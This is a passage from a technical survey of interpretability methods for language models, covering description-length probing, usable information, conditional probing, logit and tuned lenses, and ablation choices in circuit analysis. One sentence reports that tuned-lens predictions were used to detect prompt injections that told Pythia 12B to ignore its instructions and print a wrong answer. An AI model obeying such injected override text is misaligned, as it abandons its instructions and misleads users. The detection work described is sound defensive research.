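Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and control task, in which every word type has a random tag. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design with low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embedding, which doesn't depend on context. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
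|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

Without a probe, the labels would take more than 5,000 kilobits to encode. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task, while both codes are much shorter on the real one. The accuracy result makes sense, although Voita and Titov describe it as wrong. A word's embedding fully determines its random tag but not always its real one. Accuracy does not measure the size of the lookup table from words to tags. Random tags have no pattern, so every extra word type adds bits to the code whatever probe is used, whereas one short rule can cover the real tags of many words.

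The variational probes for the real and control tasks also differ in size, because training removes units that don't reduce the total description length. At layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 on the real task, and to 272 and 260 on the control. At layer 0, they shrank to 33 and 49 on the real task, and to 214 and 137 on the control. Hewitt and Liang had to try several probe sizes to find that a small one was enough, whereas here training determines the size.

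Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them had higher accuracy on the control task, while the codes were always shorter on the real task. Codelengths for the real tags varied little between probes, with the online code at layer 1 staying between 87 and 96 kilobits. For this reason, they call the method stable and say it removes the need to search for a good probe. The control codes were much less stable. At layer 1, the online code ranged from 477 kilobits for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 790 kilobits for one with a hidden layer of 50. Small probes memorise poorly, which affects codelength just as it affects selectivity. The size of the gap between the two tasks therefore still depends on the probe, even though their ranking is robust.

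They also compared trained ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word embeddings had random weights. This experiment used different data and a smaller probe. For parts of speech at layer 1, the variational code was 209 kilobits on the trained network, 273 on the random one and 483 on the embeddings alone. The online code was 192, 294 and 462 kilobits, respectively. For labelling phrases (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), the variational code was 603 kilobits on the trained network and 877 on the random one.

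A random network still makes tags much easier to extract than embeddings do, so description length doesn't remove the need for a random-network baseline. It also isn't clear that description length separates trained from random networks better than accuracy does. On part-of-speech tagging, the random network's variational code is 31% longer than the trained network's, while its error rate is about twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%). The variational and online codes disagree in one case, on coreference, which is the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). According to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that variational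 codes often overestimate the true description length and that online codes are tighter. The online code is the safer default for that reason and because it works with an ordinary probe.

### The prior and the amount of data

Both codes depend on the experimenter's choices. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a variational codelength depends on the prior, which someone could "hack" to favour some probes over others. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure serve as an implicit one, since they determine which patterns the probe learns from few examples.

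The size of the dataset can also change which layer has the shortest code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, computed online codes for ELMo's layers on the same tagging task at two dataset sizes. With 461 examples, the word embeddings had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 examples, they had the longest (about 92,400, against 52,600 and 65,500). A probe can learn quickly from a simple representation but eventually be limited by it, and which of these properties counts for more depends on the dataset size chosen.

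Whitney and colleagues fix the target performance instead. Their surplus description length adds up only the loss above a tolerance ε, for as long as the probe needs to get there:

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. In the invented example with a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the real task has a surplus of 80 bits in the first block, 60 in the second and none in the third, which makes 140. The control task has 80 + 225 + 300 = 605 and hasn't reached the tolerance yet, so its surplus is at least 605. For ELMo at a tolerance of 0.1, layer 1 had a surplus of 2,765 and layer 2 had 7,070, while the embeddings never reached the target. More data won't reverse such a ranking once both layers have reached the tolerance. The measure still depends on the training procedure, however, and now on the tolerance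 as well.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's accuracy and complexity into one number, using a fixed weighting. *Pareto Probing* measures the two separately. For each representation, it trains many probes, plots their accuracy against their complexity, and keeps only those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it summarises how well the representation does across the whole range of probe complexity.

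They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To compare the complexity of probes with different designs, they measured how well each probe could fit shuffled labels on its training set.

The plots show why simplicity can't be the only criterion. If only the simplest probes counted, the best representation for tagging would be a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word. This vector contains no grammar, but it identifies the word, and a very simple probe can't use much else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at tagging at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm.

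The researchers blame the task, since a dictionary lookup already tags 86% of English words correctly in their data. They switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find every word's grammatical parent. On this task, the area under the English frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi was an exception, with BERT slightly below fastText (0.25 and 0.27).

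*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) also considers a family of probes, but it scores each representation with a single number, the highest Bayesian evidence that any probe in the family achieves. Bayesian evidence is the probability of the labels averaged over a probe's possible weights. Different representations did best with different probes, so comparing them all with the same probe may favour one by accident.

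### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any member of V can reach:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

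Usable information is the reduction in this quantity that comes from seeing X:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a letter makes its information usable to a reader who can't break the code.

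The XOR example shows how usable information differs from mutual information. Let a and b be independent, uniformly random bits. The activation (a, b) has one bit of mutual information with a XOR b, but no usable information for linear probes, because the linear probe with the lowest loss ignores the input and assigns each answer a probability of one half. (A linear probe can classify three of the four inputs correctly, but being confidently wrong on the fourth adds more loss than it saves on the other three.) If the model also stores a XOR b on a third coordinate, the usable information rises to one bit while the mutual information stays the same. Usable information therefore reflects the model's computation, but only relative to the probe family V. If V includes the probe with two hidden units, both activations have one usable bit.

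Unlike description length, usable information doesn't reflect how many examples the experimenter needs to find the best member of V, because its definition assumes that the best member has been found. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Its simplest estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss, which is close to how Voita and Titov calculate the probe's share of the online code length.

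### What a layer adds to a baseline

Conditional probing uses this theory to improve on the usual baseline comparison, which scores one probe on the representation and another on a baseline such as word embeddings, then subtracts. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how subtraction can fail, using a hypothetical layer that encodes part of speech only for words whose tag depends on context. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer scores below the embeddings and seems to contribute nothing, even though it contains the part-of-speech information they lack.

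Their remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes. If φ is the layer under study, the score is

$$\text{Perf}([B; \varphi]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where the zeros fill the space that φ would occupy. With log loss as the measure of performance, this estimates the usable information that φ adds to B.

It also bears on Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's layer 1 beat layer 2 at tagging because word identity was easier to read there. With linear probes and the word embeddings as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues found the following, in bits:

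| Property | Layer 1, plain difference | Layer 2, plain difference | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For parts of speech, half of layer 1's lead disappears once both probes have the embeddings. The suspicion was therefore partly right, but layer 1 still has a slight lead, whereas selectivity had suggested it was behind. In the upper layers of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, conditional probing shows that the only part-of-speech information that fades is what was already available in the embeddings. Under the plain comparison, part-of-speech information as a whole seems to fade.

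A more flexible probe family would need care because the probe could compute the answer itself. If the baseline holds bit a and the layer holds only bit b, a nonlinear probe that sees both can compute their XOR, which neither input contains alone. The conditional score then credits the layer with a full bit.

### Which probes read a representation

All these methods leave the choice of probe family to the experimenter. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive it from a principle. Suppose two networks give identical output scores on every input. Call their final activations h and h′ and their output matrices Λ and Λ′, so that Λ′h′ = Λh. If the columns of Λ′ are linearly independent, this equation can be solved for h′:

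$$h' = (\Lambda'^{\top}\Lambda')^{-1}\Lambda'^{\top}\Lambda\, h$$

The second network's activations are thus a fixed linear function of the first's, or an affine one if output biases add a constant shift. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family shouldn't detect a property in one of these networks and miss it in the other just because their coordinates differ. If the family contains a probe for h, it should also contain the matching probe for h′.

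They also require the probe to be shallow, meaning that the possible scoring functions form a finite-dimensional linear space. They then prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree satisfy both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

The proof doesn't show that small neural probes are tied to one set of coordinates. A probe with ten hidden units can absorb an affine change of coordinates into its first layer, so it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because the sum of two such probes generally needs twenty hidden units. Its exclusion therefore depends on how Lee and Kondor define "shallow", and a different definition of limited capacity could include it.

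Their first requirement raises a problem for description length. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by ten shrinks the matching probe weight tenfold. This changes the number of bits needed to encode the weight under a fixed prior, even though the activations carry the same information. Codelengths from two networks are therefore comparable only if the experimenter scales their activations in a comparable way.

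An admissible probe may also extract something the model did not compute. Lee and Kondor embedded two bits in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could detect that the bits were equal, which is the negation of XOR. Linear probes stayed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.501. Degree-2 probes reached 1.000, but nothing had computed the answer before the probes multiplied the two bits.

The same caution applies to Lee and Kondor's test of subject-verb number agreement in three small Pythia language models. They trained linear probes on each word separately and combined the scores to predict whether the two words agreed. A linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a simple degree-2 combination reached 0.90 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the models encode number at each word, but the probe made the comparison between the words, and many of the pairs didn't come from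 the same sentence. Lee and Kondor also note that their symmetry argument is exact only at the final layer, and that middle layers, where most probing happens, may obey other symmetries.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measure how much information a model component could extract by giving the probe the same form as the component. They tested this with attention heads, which compute how strongly each word attends to every other. They trained new heads of the same size on BERT's frozen activations, using the attention weights to score possible parse trees. They estimate that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its parse tree, and their probe extracted 28.0 of them at layer 7. The probe extracted far less from an untrained BERT. A more restricted probe, with one matrix where an attention head has two, extracted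 only 23 bits, so a probe simpler than the component can underestimate the information available to it.

This gives capacity a meaning that a count of hidden units lacks, because 28 bits is what one of BERT's own heads could extract with suitable weights. The researchers then put the attention weights of BERT's pretrained heads into the same formula, and none of the results closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads may each compute part of the tree, or BERT may not use the trees at this step. So even a probe with exactly the right capacity measures only what the model could use.

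Description length has the same limit, because a short code shows that a given learner can extract the labels easily, but not whether later layers extract them. Some researchers therefore add an intervention. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a time-series forecasting model, computes online codes for real and control labels to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. It then tests whether the property contributes to the model's output with LEACE, a method that erases all linearly readable information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible.

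## Learned lenses that decode a prediction from each layer

A lens turns a middle-layer activation into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer, so a researcher can follow a prediction as it changes through the network. It uses the model's own vocabulary, so the experimenter doesn't have to supply labels as they would for a probe. The first lens had no trained parameters. A later, trained version works on more models, but its predictions may come partly from the lens's own training.

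### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A transformer makes its prediction from the residual stream after the last layer. It normalises that vector (the LayerNorm step) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Each layer only adds to the stream, so for any layer ℓ the final scores equal

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big]\, W_U$$

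where F_k is what layer k adds. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, drops the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

This works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it fails on several later models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the method's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the method systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average prediction over a large sample of text was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's average final prediction. By the same measure, the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters are only 0.0068 bits apart.

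Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The later layers' additions may not average to zero, in which case dropping them removes a constant that the model relies on. A learned vector b can put it back. Layers also store information along different directions, and a few coordinates with very large variance appear at some layers and not at others. A learned matrix A can translate from one layer's directions to those the unembedding matrix expects. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is an affine map, and the tuned lens learns one for each layer:

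$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

If the stream has 4,096 coordinates, each A has nearly 17 million weights. Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for 250 steps, on about 65 million tokens in all.

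The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also used its layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injections that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. The detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler detector that measured how far middle-layer activations were from normal ones did at least as well on eight of the nine. The detection results are therefore weak evidence that the lens shows what the model computes.

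### What the training target rules out

Belrose and colleagues argue that the lens avoids the problem Hewitt and Liang raised because it is trained to copy the model's own output, and this training does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned.

The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it doesn't learn from outside labels. But that output includes the results of every layer, including those after the one under study. A lens at layer 5 can reduce its training loss with any computation that predicts the final output from layer 5's activation, so it may do some of the later layers' computation itself.

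Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in English and French. At layer 5, the activation encodes only the language of the prompt. The model works out the answer by layer 20 and then gives one word a probability of 1. In the lens's training data, 80% of French prompts end in "oui" and 20% in "non". The lens can't tell French prompts apart at layer 5, so it has to give "oui" the same probability q on all of them. Its average loss in bits is

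$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{1}{q} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-q}$$

If 80% of the training prompts end in "oui" and the lens assigns "oui" a probability of q, its expected loss is 1 bit at q = 0.5, 0.92 at q = 0.95, and a minimum of 0.72 at q = 0.8. Training therefore leads the lens to assign "oui" a probability of 0.8, so the model can seem to be leaning towards an answer it has not yet computed. If someone retrained the lens on prompts of which only 30% ended in "oui", it would assign a probability of 0.3 for the same activation in the same model.

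In general, the lens approximates the average of the final outputs over all the inputs it can't distinguish. This affects any measurement of when a model decides. On prompts that end in "oui", the example lens agrees with the model from layer 5 onwards, but on prompts that end in "non" it agrees only from about layer 20. The model decides at the same layer in both cases, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the lens that "oui" takes less computation.

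Belrose and colleagues measure "prediction depth", the number of layers after which the lens's top prediction stops changing. On all eleven tasks they report, prediction depth correlated with how late in training the model's answer stopped changing, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. This may be because harder examples need more layers, but it could also be because the model learns common answers early in training and the lens outputs them by default.

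The affine form limits what the lens can compute on its own. It processes one token position at a time, so it can't retrieve information from earlier words, and it has no hidden layer to combine features. Neither limit prevents it from turning "French" into "oui".

### Checking the lens against the model

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's predictions most. To remove a direction v, they set the activation's component along v to its average over the dataset. If f is the lens and r(h, v) is the activation after the removal, the influence of v is

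$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

The search then finds the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers then removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between influence on the lens and influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

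A second test measured whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in similar ways, since both can change a lot but differently. The researchers took the part of the activation along the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the same part from another input. They then computed a cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities. On Pythia 160M, this similarity rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

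These results are good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on leftover information that the model ignores. But the lens in the French example could pass both tests. If an experimenter changes "French" to "English" at layer 5, the lens's prediction changes from "oui" to "yes". The model's output also switches to English, because its later layers need the language to choose a word. The experimenter has to hold the language fixed to expose the problem. Among French prompts, the model's output depends on the question, while the layer-5 readout stays at 0.8.

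### Frequent words in early layers

This ambiguity affects the main claim of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), that language models first guess common words and then refine the guess. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. The researchers' explanation is that early layers have gathered little context, so the model does best by falling back on word frequencies. But a lens that has to make a prediction from an uninformative activation would also do best by falling back on word frequencies.

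Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens itself makes common words dominate the early layers' predictions. They found that the average probability the lens gave each token was close to the token's average probability in the final output, but training would produce this match whether or not an early layer contains a guess. They also argue that a bias in the loss would affect every layer, since every layer's lens is trained with the same loss, whereas common words dominate only the early layers. However, later activations contain more information about the final output, so a lens relies less on averages there.

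Their strongest test was to retrain the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, so its prominence doesn't come simply from how heavily the loss weights a common token. But they reduced the weight of only one token, and the lens uses a single matrix for the whole vocabulary, so what it learns from other common words may also raise the probability of "the".

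The study also includes an experiment that doesn't use a lens. The researchers took an activation from a model that was judging the sentiment of a sentence and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The researchers also used the lens to estimate this depth, as the first layer where its top predictions were exactly the available options. The estimate matched the experiment in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but not in Llama3-8B, where the lens ranked words like "neutral" alongside the real options. The experiment supports the claim that models determine the type of answer partway through their layers, but it doesn't test the claim about common words.

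### Readouts closer to the truth than the output

A lens's prediction can also be more accurate than the model's. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. These random processes move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability of every next letter from the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Linear probes recovered belief states well from the language models' activations.

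The researchers then trained two kinds of lens. They trained the first on the correct probabilities, and for most processes its predictions were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was. Lenses trained on shuffled or random probabilities did much worse. The activations evidently contain enough information for a good prediction, but the correct probabilities are labels from outside the model, so the defence of the training target doesn't apply to this lens. Balcells and colleagues accept that the lens may find mechanisms the model doesn't use.

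The second was a standard tuned lens trained only on the model's final output. At early to middle layers, its predictions were also closer to the correct probabilities than the final output was. Balcells and colleagues reason that the better prediction must already be in the model, since this lens was not trained on the correct probabilities. They suggest that later layers move the output away from that prediction, perhaps because expectations from pretraining override it.

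Averaging could produce the same result. Suppose the correct probability of a letter is 0.7, and the model's final output is 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, for reasons that layer 10 doesn't encode. The lens minimises its loss by predicting 0.7, which would be exactly right even if no layer of the model ever produced that prediction.

The averaging explanation also fits the training objective better. The lens is trained to copy the final output, so any difference between the two is a copying error. If later layers shifted every prediction in a consistent way, the lens should have learned much of that shift too. It misses changes that it can't predict from the middle layer or that an affine map can't express. The researchers' explanation could still be right if the shift is one of those changes. One test would be to average the model's final outputs over positions with nearly the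 same belief state. If that average were as accurate as the lens, there would be no need to assume that the model contains a better prediction than it outputs.

The experiments show that the model uses the belief state. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote it in the activations, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied. But these changes worked best in the last third of the layers, later than where the lens was most accurate.

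### When the lens finds nothing

A tuned lens is only as informative as the output it is trained to copy. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared three lenses on vision-language models. These models turn patches of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model as "visual tokens". For each lens, a visual token passed if GPT-5 judged that any of the lens's top five words was related to the patch. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens that passed, averaged over layers.

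| Vision encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OLMo-7B | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 |
| SigLIP | Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

LatentLens has no trained parameters. It compares a visual token's activation with stored activations for words in nearly three million image captions and returns the closest matches.

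The tuned lens helped slightly in one case and made results worse in the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points in the last ones. This is probably because the lens learns to copy the model's final output, which need not describe the image at image-patch positions. Training for these vision-language models scored only the caption's words, so nothing taught the language model to make useful predictions at those positions.

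LatentLens's scores also warrant some caution. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the connection between OLMo and CLIP on a task with only two answers, "top" and "bottom", about 38% of visual tokens still passed because of generic words such as "background". They also didn't test whether the content LatentLens finds affects what the model does.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared lenses with steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector was the average difference between activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering worked, but the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten at most 10% of the time at any layer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88 and the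 lens 0.056.

A tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps (the paper reports 14 in this test and 10 elsewhere). But this lens was much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues designed. It could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it couldn't correct for information stored along different directions, which is the reason for learning a full matrix. It was also trained to reproduce the final activation rather than the final probabilities.

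Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on its predictions for the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's output, so it can't miss a token the model is about to produce. Yet for capitals on Llama, its top ten contained the answer at most 7.8% of the time even after steering, so the steered model must often have produced some other token first.

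Nadaf's better evidence that a failed decoding doesn't prove the answer is absent comes from a probe with one hidden layer, which recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens had the answer in its top ten guesses 8% of the time. The probe did so 91% of the time, and a control with shuffled labels 35%. The probe also scored 82% to 88% on the colours of objects, but this doesn't show that it found the colour. The control scored 88% to 99%, since ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours. Nadaf tested the probes on words outside the training set, so the control measures guessing from label frequencies, not memorising.

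The probe may still have computed the first letter from other information in the activation. A lens targets something narrower, the next token in the form that the unembedding matrix uses. The five cases in which the probe failed don't prove that the information is absent either, since a larger decoder might succeed.

### Controls for a learned lens

Some controls from probing also work for lenses, with small changes. The simplest is a bias-only lens, which keeps the learned vector b and drops the matrix A. Belrose and colleagues define it on the way to the full tuned lens, but their main experiments compare only the logit lens and the full tuned lens. Testing the bias-only lens as well would show how much of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from a fixed shift. A stricter control would ignore the activation and learn a single set of probabilities for all inputs. If its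 top prediction were the same common word that the tuned lens gives at layer 1, the early guesses that Gupta and colleagues describe might come entirely from the lens.

A current-token baseline would predict the model's final output from the current token alone. The token's embedding stays in the residual stream, so an early lens can learn that "York" often follows "New" without using anything the layers compute. Balcells and colleagues compared the models' final outputs with a predictor that uses only the last letter, and the smallest model did no better than this predictor on 10 of the 40 processes. They didn't make the same comparison for their lenses.

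A random-weights baseline needs more adaptation, because training a lens to predict an untrained network's output isn't useful. An experimenter could instead randomise only the layers up to the one under study and train the lens to predict the intact model's final output from the resulting activations. If this lens were nearly as accurate as the original, most of the original's accuracy would come from the lens's own training and from information about the input that the randomised layers preserve. Researchers have tested lenses with causal checks, shuffled and random targets, and the down-weighting of "the", but this baseline and the current-token baseline are still proposals.

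An auditor examining a fine-tuned model can also use a lens trained on the original model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of conversations, it matched Vicuna's final output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A lens from the original model isn't trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs, so it can't have learned from them to anticipate a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. It can still add associations that it learned from the original model.

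## Fitted ablation constants and learned masks in circuit studies

Ablation tests what a model uses more directly than a probe or a lens does, but its result depends on the replacement value as well as on what was removed. Some methods use an optimiser to set the replacement value or select which components to keep, and part of the result may come from that fitting.

Much of the research uses a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They ablated the other heads and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (a logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability). The circuit kept 87% of the full model's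 difference. This percentage is a common measure of a circuit's faithfulness.

### What different replacements remove

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Resample ablation takes the output from another prompt, drawn at random from the same task. Counterfactual ablation takes it from a paired prompt that differs only in the detail that matters. For IOI, the pair is the same sentence with three different names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. (Several papers call this resampling too.)

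*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct. The paper uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use resampling, but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

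The IOI circuit's score also depends on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues found that ablating individual connections rather than whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, and that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gives a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on a given sentence.

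Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that is otherwise the same. If a component's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing it with the value v gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a(x) - a(x')}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. Replacing the activation of 10 with a dataset mean of 7 is a dose of −0.5, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −4, far beyond what the false statement would produce. Zeroing this neuron therefore removes the signal for "true" and also inserts an exaggerated signal for "false".

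The scale may also explain why later components seem to compensate for an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four language models and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the model's verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those opposed the ablated signal. A component that always opposes a signal does so less strongly when the signal weakens, which can look like a repair triggered by the ablation. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1, so researchers can't use it to correct the result of a zero ablation at −4.

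### The constant that does least damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

Suppose a model assigns probability one to the correct answer out of two, and one component determines which answer it chooses. If the experimenter removes the component's information and the model responds sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of one half, and its loss is one bit. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other answer, the model assigns probability one to the wrong answer, and its loss is infinite. Only the one-bit loss measures the information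 the component carried.

To keep spoofing low, optimal ablation replaces the component with whichever constant leaves the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here M(X; a) is the model's output on prompt X with the component set to a, and the loss is usually the KL divergence from the intact model's output. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

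No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. Let A be any such replacement, fixed or random. Its expected loss is the average of g over the values A can take, and an average can't be below the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[g(A)\big] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

This covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement comes from a similar sentence and so can leak information about the original. Counterfactual pairs are also hard to build for many tasks. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most replacement activations come from the wrong word.

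Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on IOI. The loss gap measures how far ablating a component moves the output from the intact model's. The table compares the loss gap under optimal ablation with the gap under each of the other methods, and shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
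|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over the optimal gap to spoofing. That would make spoofing about 89% of what zero ablation measures for the median component.

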